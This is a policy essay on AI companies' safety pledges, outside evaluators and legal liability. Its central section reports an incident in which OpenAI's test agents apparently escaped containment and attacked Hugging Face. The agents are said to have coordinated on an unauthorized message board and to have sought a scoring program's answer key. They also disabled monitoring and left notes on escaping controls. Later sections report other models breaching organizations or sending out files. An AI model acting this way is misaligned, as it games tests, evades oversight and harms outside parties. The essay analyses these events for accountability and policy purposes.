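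All of these scores depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public evidence, but only the commitment on public reporting had required companies to publish any. A company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Points can also mislead. Meta received one for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful.

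Vague promises make scoring even harder. The White House signatories committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count. They recommended that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company had kept its word. Companies could then publish that evidence within, for example, six months. The White House obtained another set of pledges in September 2026.

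### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers made their promises conditional on what competitors do. METR, which helped devise the first policies of this kind in 2023, suggested that a developer could reserve the right to continue dangerous work if others were continuing theirs and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

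Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, they write, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

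Anthropic was not the only developer to retreat from its safety pledges. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind in effect voided its earlier pledge to pause, and Meta also retreated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

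A clause that releases a developer from its pledge when its rivals are careless makes signing less risky, because the developer won't have to be the only careful one. But the developer decides whether its rivals are careless enough to justify using the clause, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that they are.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's existing safeguards remain company commitments, but security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights is now an industry recommendation.

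Anthropic argues mainly that if one developer pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (interview excerpted in Issuepedia, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

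Anthropic (2026) also said when it announced the change that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organization RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible." The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

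Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts less weight on competition. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes the change mainly as fixing design flaws and says he had pushed for it for about a year. He thinks rigid promises are hard to get right when the technology changes so quickly. He says a slowdown might be worthwhile if every other developer were certain to join, but he does not find that plausible. He also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

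The new policy has its own commitments about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it will delay its own models |
|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model | To have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
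| It has strong evidence that one competitor has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept an appendix of commitments about competitors. Each promise takes effect only when Anthropic has good evidence about other companies, and Anthropic expects it will often lack such evidence. A competitor that refuses outside checks therefore makes the second promise less likely to apply. If all the leading developers passed serious audits, Anthropic would find it much harder to say it did not know how careful they were.

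One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board," and the institute asked the company to reverse it. Williams and Freund also criticized the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other developers would copy the retreat without the new reporting that came with it. They argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. They still came to prefer the new policy, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and thought it better for the company to say so than to leave in place a promise it would not honor. Their doubt is hard to test, because Anthropic said in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while other developers continued, had not yet arisen.

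### The outside review that Anthropic added

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risk, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must submit the report to an outside reviewer if it covers a model capable of compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, and if the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge whether its conclusions are right. Anthropic's own executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions go that far. The trust helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

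The reviewer would see nearly everything and have 30 days to comment publicly on Anthropic's reasoning and on whether the redactions were justified. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They must keep confidential information secret but may criticize the company freely. Anthropic can avoid a compulsory review by publishing more, which gives it a reason to disclose. But the requirement applies only to extremely capable models. Anthropic was running trial reviews, although it said in February that none of its current models required one.

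Anthropic also promised to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic's change log. This reduced management's control over whether a review takes place.

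### Testing without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a public model without asking the developer first, but they may not be able to for long. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards because criminals make such attempts, though safety researchers also have to make them to find out whether the safeguards work.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise good-faith safety researchers a safe harbor from lawsuits and account suspensions. According to Wang and colleagues, Longpre's group found that companies' bounty rules and protections for researchers were unclear and uneven, and argued that they discouraged outsiders from reporting problems. The White House signatories had promised to encourage such reporting.

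A safe harbor would expose few trade secrets, since these researchers see only what any customer can see. The developer would mainly lose control over who tests its models, when they test them and what they publish. Developers have been readier to offer bounties, which let them keep much of that control. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had bounty programs, and Meta's bounties covered some catastrophic risks. Anthropic's program had hundreds of participants. But a bounty covers only the problems the developer chooses, and researchers who work outside its rules may have no protection. It is unclear how many developers have promised not to sue or suspend researchers, because neither the White House study nor the Future of Life Institute has an indicator specifically for such promises.

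### Whether public scoring changed anyone's conduct

AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, showed the clearest improvement, with its score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rising from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Companies that prepare their own reports for the index and engage with the index team score considerably higher, so the index probably led some of them to publish more. There is no comparable evidence that it changed how they built or tested their models.

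Larger developers had less reason to respond. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The index infers that they want to avoid a low score but see little advantage in a high one.

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part in the Future of Life Institute's survey, calling this a first and a win for transparency. However, companies are graded partly on whether they answer the survey, and xAI stopped answering in 2026. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe, and these may explain the new framework as well as the grading does. Anthropic had the top grade, a C+, both before and after it dropped its pledge to pause.

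Specific criticism may have had more effect than grades. By mid-March 2026, Williams and Freund had objected that Anthropic required outside review only under narrow conditions. Six weeks later, Anthropic gave its trust the power to request such a review, but it did not say that the criticism had prompted the change. It did credit readers with two clarifications in version 3.1 of the policy, though it said neither significantly changed the substance.

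There is better evidence that a pledge can change the company that makes it. Karnofsky says that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like the original policy, because many busy departments had to cooperate and the policy gave them a common target. He has an interest in defending such policies, but he also admits that this one may have drawn effort away from ordinary security work. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to publish such frameworks, so the companies that made these promises voluntarily also helped shape the rules that now bind their competitors.

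## OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack: an outside investigation, then a lawsuit

The 2023 pledges let each developer decide when outsiders could examine its work. In July 2026 OpenAI lost some of that freedom because Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, disclosed the attack before OpenAI did.

OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack. It had turned off the safeguards used in its public models and was running the agents in a test environment that should have had no internet connection. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face staff detected the intrusion, reported it to the FBI and disclosed it publicly on July 16. By its own account, OpenAI had not known that its agents had escaped. It concluded on July 20 that they were probably responsible, and announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" the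 next day, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including its internal reviews of the attack, any complaints about the safety of its testing, and notes in which an agent apparently explained to later versions of itself how to escape the company's controls. They warned that a court could penalize OpenAI if such records went missing. They also asked it to stop testing whether its models could carry out complex attacks until it showed that it could run such tests safely. No outside investigator had yet reported, so the attorneys general relied on press articles, Hugging Face's technical timeline and OpenAI's announcement.

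OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, examine the attack. All three published reports on August 26. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The attorneys general had written three weeks earlier that the agents wanted the answer key.

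When OpenAI let the investigators in, it could no longer keep the attack secret, and it could gain from an account that outsiders had checked. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman later cited the independent report in the company's defense. Limiting the investigators to the week of the attack let OpenAI avoid an independent account of the other weeks of hacking, but it also made it easier for critics to say that the company was hiding something.

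Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation in early September. On September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16.

### What California alleges

The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office names OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business, OpenAI Group PBC, as defendants. It makes two legal claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance.

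The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI violated it by letting agents enter other organizations' systems without permission and by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI had given assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. One of those policies was the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published plan for handling severe risks, which called for continuous monitoring, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an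 AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

A public nuisance is a condition that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. Polluted water is a traditional example, and California has also used the theory against makers of lead paint. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. OpenAI could answer that the attack lasted less than three days and is over. To rebut this, Bonta needs to show that the danger continues. His key evidence is OpenAI's statement to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

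Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents," but IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported 80 losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have harmed nobody outside the company, but others were clearly serious. Bonta alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that in June an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

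The state wants several remedies:

| Remedy | What it would mean for OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Injunction | A court order to change how it tests, including better monitoring and secure test environments |
| Abatement | An order to remove the danger that makes its testing a public nuisance |
| Restitution | Returning money or property that it acquired through unfair competition |
| Disgorgement | Giving up profits from the alleged misconduct |
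| Civil penalties | $2,500 from each defendant for each violation |

If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. But a court could instead count misleading statements or the people they reached. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each. An appeals court later reduced the amount to $302 million. OpenAI's largest financial risk may therefore come from what it told the public about its testing rather than from how many times its agents escaped.

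The injunction could matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the injunction would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The lawsuit could also reveal some of what an audit would. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened." Myrow adds that a settlement before trial could prevent this.

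### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab." He said the company had published detailed reports, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. According to Myrow, he also denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the state, saying it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had identified no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

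OpenAI's point that other companies have the same problem is a weak defense to a claim of carelessness. US courts treat common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care, but they can find that a whole industry has been careless. The best-known example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. OpenAI's point is a stronger argument against an injunction that would burden OpenAI but not its competitors. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

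### Where the evidence came from

Much of the state's case rests on information from OpenAI, but OpenAI volunteered only some of it.

| Allegation | Likely source | What silence by OpenAI could have hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked Hugging Face and took about 17,600 actions | Hugging Face's records | Possibly whose agents they were, but not the attack |
| About 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 joined the attack | METR's investigation | These details, unless the state obtained the logs |
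| OpenAI tested models without their usual safeguards | OpenAI's July announcement | This fact, unless the state obtained internal records |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI's answers to the attorney general's office | The number, unless investigators forced it out |
| Agents suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring | An OpenAI report from October | Probably the whole problem |
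| More capable models are harder to supervise | OpenAI research from November | OpenAI's own finding, though others study the question |

The state can also use OpenAI's publications in court more easily than METR's. The rule against hearsay generally keeps out out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true, but a defendant's own statements are a long-standing exception. METR's conclusions come from a third party, so California might have to call METR's researchers as witnesses or persuade the judge that OpenAI had adopted the findings as its own. However, the state can go directly to OpenAI for the logs that METR studied.

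Bonta also argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That description helps OpenAI if people take it to mean that nobody could have expected such an attack, but it helps less given the company's years of warnings that such attacks were coming.

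### Why a developer might prefer not to know

If a developer tests its safeguards, finds a gap and does nothing, a plaintiff can use the test records against it. Not testing is also a legal risk, because a plaintiff can argue that a reasonable company would have looked for the gap. OpenAI faces both accusations. The fifteen attorneys general wrote that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

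An example shows when the law can discourage testing. Suppose a test environment has a gap with a 10 percent chance of leading to a break-in. The victims would recover $100 million, or $150 million if documents show that the developer knew about the gap. Repairs cost $12 million, and the test costs almost nothing.

| What the developer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Does not test | $10 million |
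| Tests and leaves the gap | $15 million |
| Tests and repairs the gap | $12 million |

Once the developer knows about the gap, repairing it is cheaper than leaving it. But never finding out is cheaper than either, so a developer that cares only about its own costs will not test. It would test if repairs cost $5 million, because testing and repairing would then be the cheapest choice. It would also test if courts treated the failure to test as carelessness and made the developer pay victims $130 million. Skipping the test would then cost $13 million on average, against $12 million for testing and repairing.

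Holding developers liable for what a test reveals can therefore discourage them from testing, though also holding them liable for failing to test can restore the incentive. The letter from the attorneys general shows another danger, because they asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' hacking abilities until it could show that it did so safely. The request made sense after such an attack, but OpenAI also needs these tests to learn how strong its containment must be.

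### What legal privilege protects

Lawyers can reduce the risk of creating harmful documents by using legal privilege, which lets a party withhold certain material from its opponents and the court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that this privilege can cover what employees tell their company's lawyers, but does not cover the underlying facts. If an OpenAI engineer tells a company lawyer that a password was exposed, the message may be privileged, but the engineer may still have to testify about the password, and the state can still obtain the server logs.

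A related rule protects work product, the material that lawyers and people working for them prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The rule can cover an outside expert's analysis, but hiring the expert through a law firm does not always protect it. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and the court found that the bank would have wanted much the same report even if nobody had sued.

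A regular safety audit is even harder to protect from disclosure, because its purpose is to find out whether the developer's systems are safe, which the developer would want to know even without a lawsuit. Some companies have asked courts to recognize a separate privilege for honest criticism of their own conduct, arguing that they will otherwise stop investigating themselves. A California appeals court refused to create one in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), leaving any new privilege to the legislature.

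Privilege also conflicts with the reason for inviting outsiders in. OpenAI could have hired investigators through its lawyers and kept their findings confidential, but then the findings could not have reassured anyone. Publishing a report ends its confidentiality and may expose related material. A right to redact the report controls only what the public reads. A court can still order the developer or the evaluator to produce the full version, though the judge can restrict who sees trade secrets.

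### What happens to evidence of later repairs

A company might also hesitate to fix a problem after an accident because the repair could look like an admission of fault. To prevent this, California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using later precautions to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. Federal courts have a similar rule. The state therefore cannot use the more isolated test environments OpenAI built after July to prove that the company was negligent in using the old ones.

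The protection has limits. A plaintiff can still mention the repair for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim that nothing safer was possible. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the rule does not apply to strict liability for defective products. Many courts also admit the investigation that led to a repair even when they exclude the repair itself, so OpenAI's description of what went wrong may be usable even where its list of new safeguards is not. The rule limits only what a plaintiff can use as proof, so it does not let a company withhold documents about its repairs.

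It also gives no protection against the next accident. If OpenAI identified a weakness in August and an agent exploited it in October, the August findings would be evidence that the company knew about it. Repairs can help OpenAI when the state seeks an injunction, though, because it can argue that it has already made the changes a judge might order. Bonta can respond that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, as OpenAI reported in October. He can also point to the pause in training its most capable models, which OpenAI announced on September 25 and ended on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire.

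### Whether California punished openness

A lawyer at another developer could read this history as a warning. OpenAI admitted responsibility, invited investigators and published their findings. Within three months, California was suing the company and quoting OpenAI's own research.

But OpenAI could not have avoided the lawsuit just by staying silent in July, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and gone to the FBI. The most important evidence existed whether or not outsiders analyzed it. OpenAI could not safely destroy that evidence either, because more than three weeks before METR and Redwood published, the fifteen attorneys general had demanded that it preserve its records. For the July attack, the extra legal cost of an outside examination (k in the disclosure model) was therefore probably small.

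California also had reasons unrelated to METR to watch OpenAI. Bonta's office had cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and signed a binding agreement with it. This required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In May 2026, two months before the attack, a coalition of more than 50 groups asked Bonta to revisit the deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The groups mainly cared about OpenAI's charitable mission, but an attack by its agents gave Bonta another reason to show he was enforcing the law. Other states had also sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, beginning with Florida in June.

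Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes this. If Bonta is right, OpenAI was more forthcoming with investigators it had chosen than with an official who could punish it. A company facing a lawsuit has a reason to behave that way, since it can limit what an invited evaluator examines and publishes.

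The warning is more accurate about what OpenAI published later. Bonta used its October report on agents that disabled monitoring and its November research on supervision, both of which might never have become public if the company had kept quiet. Other developers could respond by sharing such findings only with a small group, or by describing them more vaguely. A legislator who wants developers to keep publishing such research would have to protect the disclosure without excusing the failures it reveals, which is easier for a research finding than for an attack on another company.

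### How other developers fared

Anthropic is the closest comparison. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

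That month, Bonta said his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but his November suit names only OpenAI. Anthropic had also admitted to such incidents, which suggests that admitting to them is not enough to bring a lawsuit. This does not prove that Anthropic's way of disclosing protected it, because OpenAI reported far more losses of control, hundreds of its agents took part in one attack, and it had an existing agreement with the state. Bonta may also sue Anthropic later.

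Pusateri's reference to "every major AI lab" would include Google and Meta, but he gave no examples. His statement therefore does not show whether either company had an incident as serious as OpenAI's, or how quickly it told the people affected. Competitors can also make such problems public. In October, Cohere said that Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, according to The Vanguard USA.

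The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the whole industry, but Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. In the meantime, an injunction in California would apply only to OpenAI, which might have to spend more on containment and release models later while its rivals would not. OpenAI therefore has a commercial as well as a legal reason to ask for what Pusateri called "practical safety standards for the entire industry."

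## Bargaining over evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

While state officials were demanding OpenAI's records, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered outsiders far more access than ever before. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he proposed embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match this.

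The promises covered what evaluators could see and what they could publish. Altman spoke of "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Amodei wrote that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence," according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express.

Only ten months earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. Outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.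 A model can do damage inside the company long before customers see it, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack supports its argument, since the agents escaped during internal testing.

On September 29, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that included independent evaluation among its four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it set no rules for how the evaluations should work, so a developer could comply by accepting a much narrower evaluation than the one Amodei had described.

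### Why the companies made the offer

The summer's incidents are the best-documented source of pressure. Boise State Public Radio reported that Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people in the field and Anthropic had announced its own plan. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* described growing pressure from regulators, companies and researchers, and noted that AI agents had broken out of secured environments.

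The companies gave other reasons. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions, and that evaluators could report their conclusions about evidence it kept private. OpenAI said in November that its program supported its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro took this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, which goes further than what OpenAI said.

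The threat of regulation probably mattered too. The Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and a working system of evaluators would help them argue that self-policing was enough. But OpenAI was also asking for safety standards that would bind the whole industry, so a wish to avoid regulation cannot fully explain its offer.

The link to the stock market is also an inference. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November, in what could be the largest initial public offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Investors might value an outsider's assurance that the company's risks are under control, but evaluators might also leak trade secrets that are part of what investors are buying. A company preparing to sell shares could therefore have good reason to promise access and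 then bargain hard over publication.

Employees may have added to the pressure. Developers compete for researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety, and a resignation in protest embarrasses and harms the company. However, neither company gave unhappy staff as a reason for its program. The best-known public letter about embedded evaluators appeared on September 18, six days after the pledges, so it could have influenced the terms but not the decision to make the offer.

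Rivalry probably explains why OpenAI responded so quickly. Once Anthropic had offered to admit evaluators, silence from OpenAI would have invited suspicion that it had more to hide. Matching the offer in a public post committed OpenAI to little, because the more demanding details came later. Other executives were less eager. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organizations control oversight. Jensen Huang of Nvidia suggested that each company was responsible for the safety of its own products and should not release one it had doubts about, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

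### What the evaluators asked for

More than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, signed the letter of September 18, and the number later passed 200. The signers wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. They also said that an independent evaluator should not be owned or governed by AI developers, have other significant business with them, or receive any payment that depends on what it finds.

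Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on September 30, 2026, proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored the findings when making decisions. Testing specific claims gives both sides a defined task, and the public can see whether the evaluator completed it. But the developer has to agree to the list of claims, so the list may not cover a serious problem.

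METR published its own proposal on October 14. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Private interviews matter because an engineer may be reluctant to describe a mistake in front of a manager.

### The dispute over publication

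Anthropic and OpenAI both worried that evaluators would take their secrets to rivals, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One of them said the measures under discussion included having the developers' employees watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The first would make private interviews impossible. The second could leave some developers without a good evaluator, because few organizations can do this work. METR, for example, had agreements with both companies by November.

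A developer also has to worry about an evaluator's security. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

A developer's commercial secrets can also be evidence of risk. For example, the way a developer rewards a model during training may be commercially valuable and may also explain why the model learned to cheat. A person familiar with past dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

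On October 5, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI and Anthropic still wanted tight editorial control of the evaluators' reports. This was hard to reconcile with the companies' September promises. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, and one source later described the company as more open in negotiations.

Reuters gave no reason for the shift. Its story appeared the following week, too late to have caused it, although its reporters may already have been asking questions. The September pledges had also strengthened the evaluators' position, because an evaluator that withdrew could quote Amodei's words to explain why. METR could afford to withdraw because it takes no payment from developers and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

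Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, which is a form of editorial control, while those evaluators learned how its models worked.

OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But some existing contracts in the industry give developers more power. One that Reuters saw bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on the firms they work with, but few of those firms have the job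 of telling the public whether a product is dangerous.

### What each company agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16. The table also includes Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. The table mentions reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding the results they want.

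| | METR at Anthropic | Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR, Goodfire and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with a few exclusions | "Comparable to an employee's" when announced; more limited than METR's as of October | Six people; agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff only | METR: the largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire: the inner workings of models in training. Transluce: OpenAI's own alignment tests |
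| Duration | Not reported | Five-year investment plan; length of evaluation not reported | Four months | Not reported |
| Who pays | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic | Not reported | METR takes no payment from developers; not reported for the others |
| Who publishes | METR, with no veto by Anthropic | More limited rights than METR's | Apollo, in two reports | The evaluators; Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
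| Redaction rights | Narrow categories set in advance | Not reported | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Confidential information |
| Whether redactions may be disclosed | Yes, and METR may dispute them publicly | Not reported | Yes, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions | Yes, if they are major, under OpenAI's stated practice |
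| Compared with the pledge | Close on both access and publication | Too early to tell | Fairly close on publication, well short on access | Well short on access |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei promised. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. It withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it generally tries to share details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This separation reduces the risk of leaks and leaves METR free to work with other developers.

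Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic chose METR. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot choose them or end the arrangement when it dislikes their findings.

The company has less generous terms for other evaluators. It is creating three levels of access:

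| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio is at the first level. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterward. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report, so its place at the first level is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic told Reuters about letting evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish.

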